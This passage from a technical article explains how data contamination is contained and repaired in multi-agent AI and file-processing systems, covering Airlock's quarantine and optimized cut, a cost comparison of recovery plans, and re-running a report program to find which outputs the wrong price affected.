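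***t*(*u* became tainted) ≤ *t*(*v* used *u*)**

Process-file graphs use the same ordering rule. Airlock treats every input a task received as used unless the task declares which ones it used. If the report process ran as one task, Airlock would taint all three reports, as a process-file graph does.

Airlock can then apply a full quarantine, which pauses all tainted tasks and holds back their outputs. Alternatively, it can use an optimized cut, in which it looks for the least disruptive set of permissions to withdraw so that tainted work can't reach a protected action, such as switching on a device.

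Zhan and colleagues compared both with the controls in two common agent frameworks, A2A and LangGraph. A run counted as contained if no tainted action reached a protected target after the alert:

| Response | Runs contained | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
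| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. The medians exaggerate the gap between Airlock's two responses, quarantine and the optimized cut, since the difference in matched runs was only 2.9 percentage points and could have been chance. There was a real gap when faulty agents kept creating new tasks, with quarantine keeping 54% of the healthy work and the optimized cut keeping all of it.

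Full quarantine blocks a lot of harmless work. In a test with real lamps and meeting rooms, someone asked an assistant six questions about the day's schedule, which contained one corrupted booking. Quarantine stopped the assistant from answering any of them. With the optimized cut, the assistant answered five correctly and got the question about the corrupted room wrong.

In another test, three coding agents revised a document together, and one received an outdated copy three times. Airlock tainted 11 of the 22 entries on their shared message board. Zhan and colleagues explain that Airlock tracks whether an agent was exposed to data, not whether the data influenced what it wrote. The taint also remained when an agent read a tainted document to fix it, so the researchers suggest letting a person approve the repaired version.

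In most tests, the alert named the faulty output. When the alert named only a later symptom, Airlock contained none of the nine runs in which the fault had also spread along other branches. With 63 agents, it contained only one of 22 runs, because its central log fell up to about two minutes behind.

Airlock doesn't reverse completed actions or clean up an agent's memory. Quarantining the three reports would stop anyone from sending the wrong invoice, but somebody would still have to work out which reports to replace.

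### What each kind of mistake costs

There is little published evidence on the resources needed for recovery. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any way to roll back an agent's changes, and none reported how well recovery worked or what resources it required after data had been corrupted. The calculation below therefore uses invented but plausible figures.

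Suppose a process-file graph flags 200 files and 60% of them are clean, which is within the range that Ji and colleagues reported for Rain's coarse graphs. That makes 120 clean files and 80 contaminated ones. We also assume that:

- **Reverting:** restoring an old copy of a clean file destroys half an hour of good work.
- **Checking:** a person takes 10 minutes to check a file and never gets it wrong.
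- **Missing:** a contaminated file that nobody repairs costs 40 hours to sort out later.
- **Finer analysis:** replaying the programs under a byte-level tracker takes 8 hours of someone's time and clears 108 of the 120 clean files.
- **Repairing:** fixing the contaminated files costs the same under every plan, so we can leave it out.

| Plan | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| revert all 200 files | 120 × 0.5 | 60.0 |
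| check all 200 files | 200 ÷ 6 | 33.3 |
| finer analysis, then check the 92 still flagged | 8 + 92 ÷ 6 | 23.3 |
| the same, but the analysis misses one contaminated file | 8 + 91 ÷ 6 + 40 | 63.2 |

The finer analysis saves 10 hours if it misses nothing. Missing one file turns that saving into a loss of about 30 hours and makes the plan slightly worse than reverting everything.

More generally, let *N* be the number of flagged files, *f* the share that are clean, *q* the share of clean files that the finer analysis clears, and *r* the hours needed to check one file. Let *A* be the hours of work the analysis takes, *k* the number of contaminated files it misses, and *H* the hours of harm from each. The finer analysis beats checking everything if:

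***q* × *f* × *N* × *r* > *A* + *k* × (*H* − *r*)**

With these figures and no misses, byte-level tracking is worth using once the graph flags about 89 files. If the graph flags 200, byte-level tracking is worth using only if it misses fewer than 0.25 files on average, or about 0.3% of the 80 contaminated files. Data-only byte tracking is far less reliable than that on programs with many branches.

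The answer changes if files take longer to check. If each takes an hour, the finer analysis saves 100 hours when it misses nothing, and it is still the better choice if it misses two files. Byte-level tracking is therefore most useful for large files that take a long time to check, particularly if programs mostly copied the data into them.

Rerunning the programs may take even less time. If the programs behind 150 of the 200 files can run unattended, and setting that up takes 4 hours, a person has to check only the other 50. The total is 4 + 50 ÷ 6, or about 12.3 hours, and the result for the 150 files doesn't depend on tags.

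### Repairing the three reports

To apply each remedy to the running example, suppose the report process runs every week and a manager has swapped two shifts in `rota.pdf` by hand since the latest run.

| Output | Restore last week's copy | Use byte tags to correct it | Re-run with a price of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoice.pdf` | brings back an out-of-date invoice | finds the wrong price | differs, so replace it |
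| `rota.pdf` | loses this week's shifts and the swaps | correctly leaves it alone | same, so leave it alone |
| `summary.txt` | loses this week's notes | misses the warning line | differs, so replace it |

People rarely want an old copy of an output, because it reflects other old inputs as well as the old price. Byte tags are more useful, but they show only where the wrong price went, so someone still has to recalculate any total on the invoice.

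Re-running the process settles all three reports without any byte-level tracking:

1. Copy the three input files, as they were at the time of the original run, into an isolated folder.
2. Change the price from 120 back to 90 and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the report program with the original date and time, and with no network access.
4. Compare each new report with the one that the program originally wrote.

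Step 4 must compare the new rota with the rota as the program first wrote it. The current file would also differ from the new rota, but only because of the manager's swaps. A saved hash of each original output is enough, since we only need to know whether the files match.

If nobody kept the original outputs or their hashes, we can do dual execution after the fact by running the program once with 120 and once with 90 and comparing the results.

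The process-file graph is still useful for finding which programs to re-run next. If a payroll program read the original rota, we don't need to run it again, because the rota would have been the same. If an accounts program read the invoice, we run it on the corrected invoice and compare its outputs in the same way. The graph can safely include too many programs, but if it leaves one out, that program's contaminated files stay uncorrected.

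### When re-running doesn't work

**External effects.** A program may send an email, charge a card or move a machine. When LangGraph returned to a checkpoint in Zhan and colleagues' tests, it repeated 25 external actions. Isolating the program prevents the repeats but doesn't undo the first run's actions. If a customer has already received the wrong invoice, the only remedy is a compensating action, such as sending a corrected invoice. Retro does something similar on a small scale by emailing users the difference between what their screens showed and should have shown.

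Rerunning the report program on today's files can give the wrong answer if someone has overwritten the staff list or upgraded the program since the original run. If another product now costs 150, the summary contains the warning line with either price, so the comparison would wrongly show that the original summary was unaffected. This is a good reason to keep old versions of input files even where recording whole processes is impractical.

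Random numbers, thread timing and language models can all make two runs of the same program differ. Kim and colleagues ran into a subtler case, in which removing Eve's account caused the command that created Alice's account to assign her a different user number when it was rerun. Retro would then have had to redo Alice's whole session, so they made it try the original number first.

Retro couldn't repeat remote login sessions, because the other computer would have had to take part again and agree on new encryption keys. It listed the affected sessions for the administrator to redo. The same problem arises when a person reads a contaminated report and then types something into another file.

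If the run was recorded, byte-level tracking of the recording is often the best remaining evidence in these cases. It can confirm that the wrong price reached a file and show where, but a person still has to check any flagged file in which it finds nothing.
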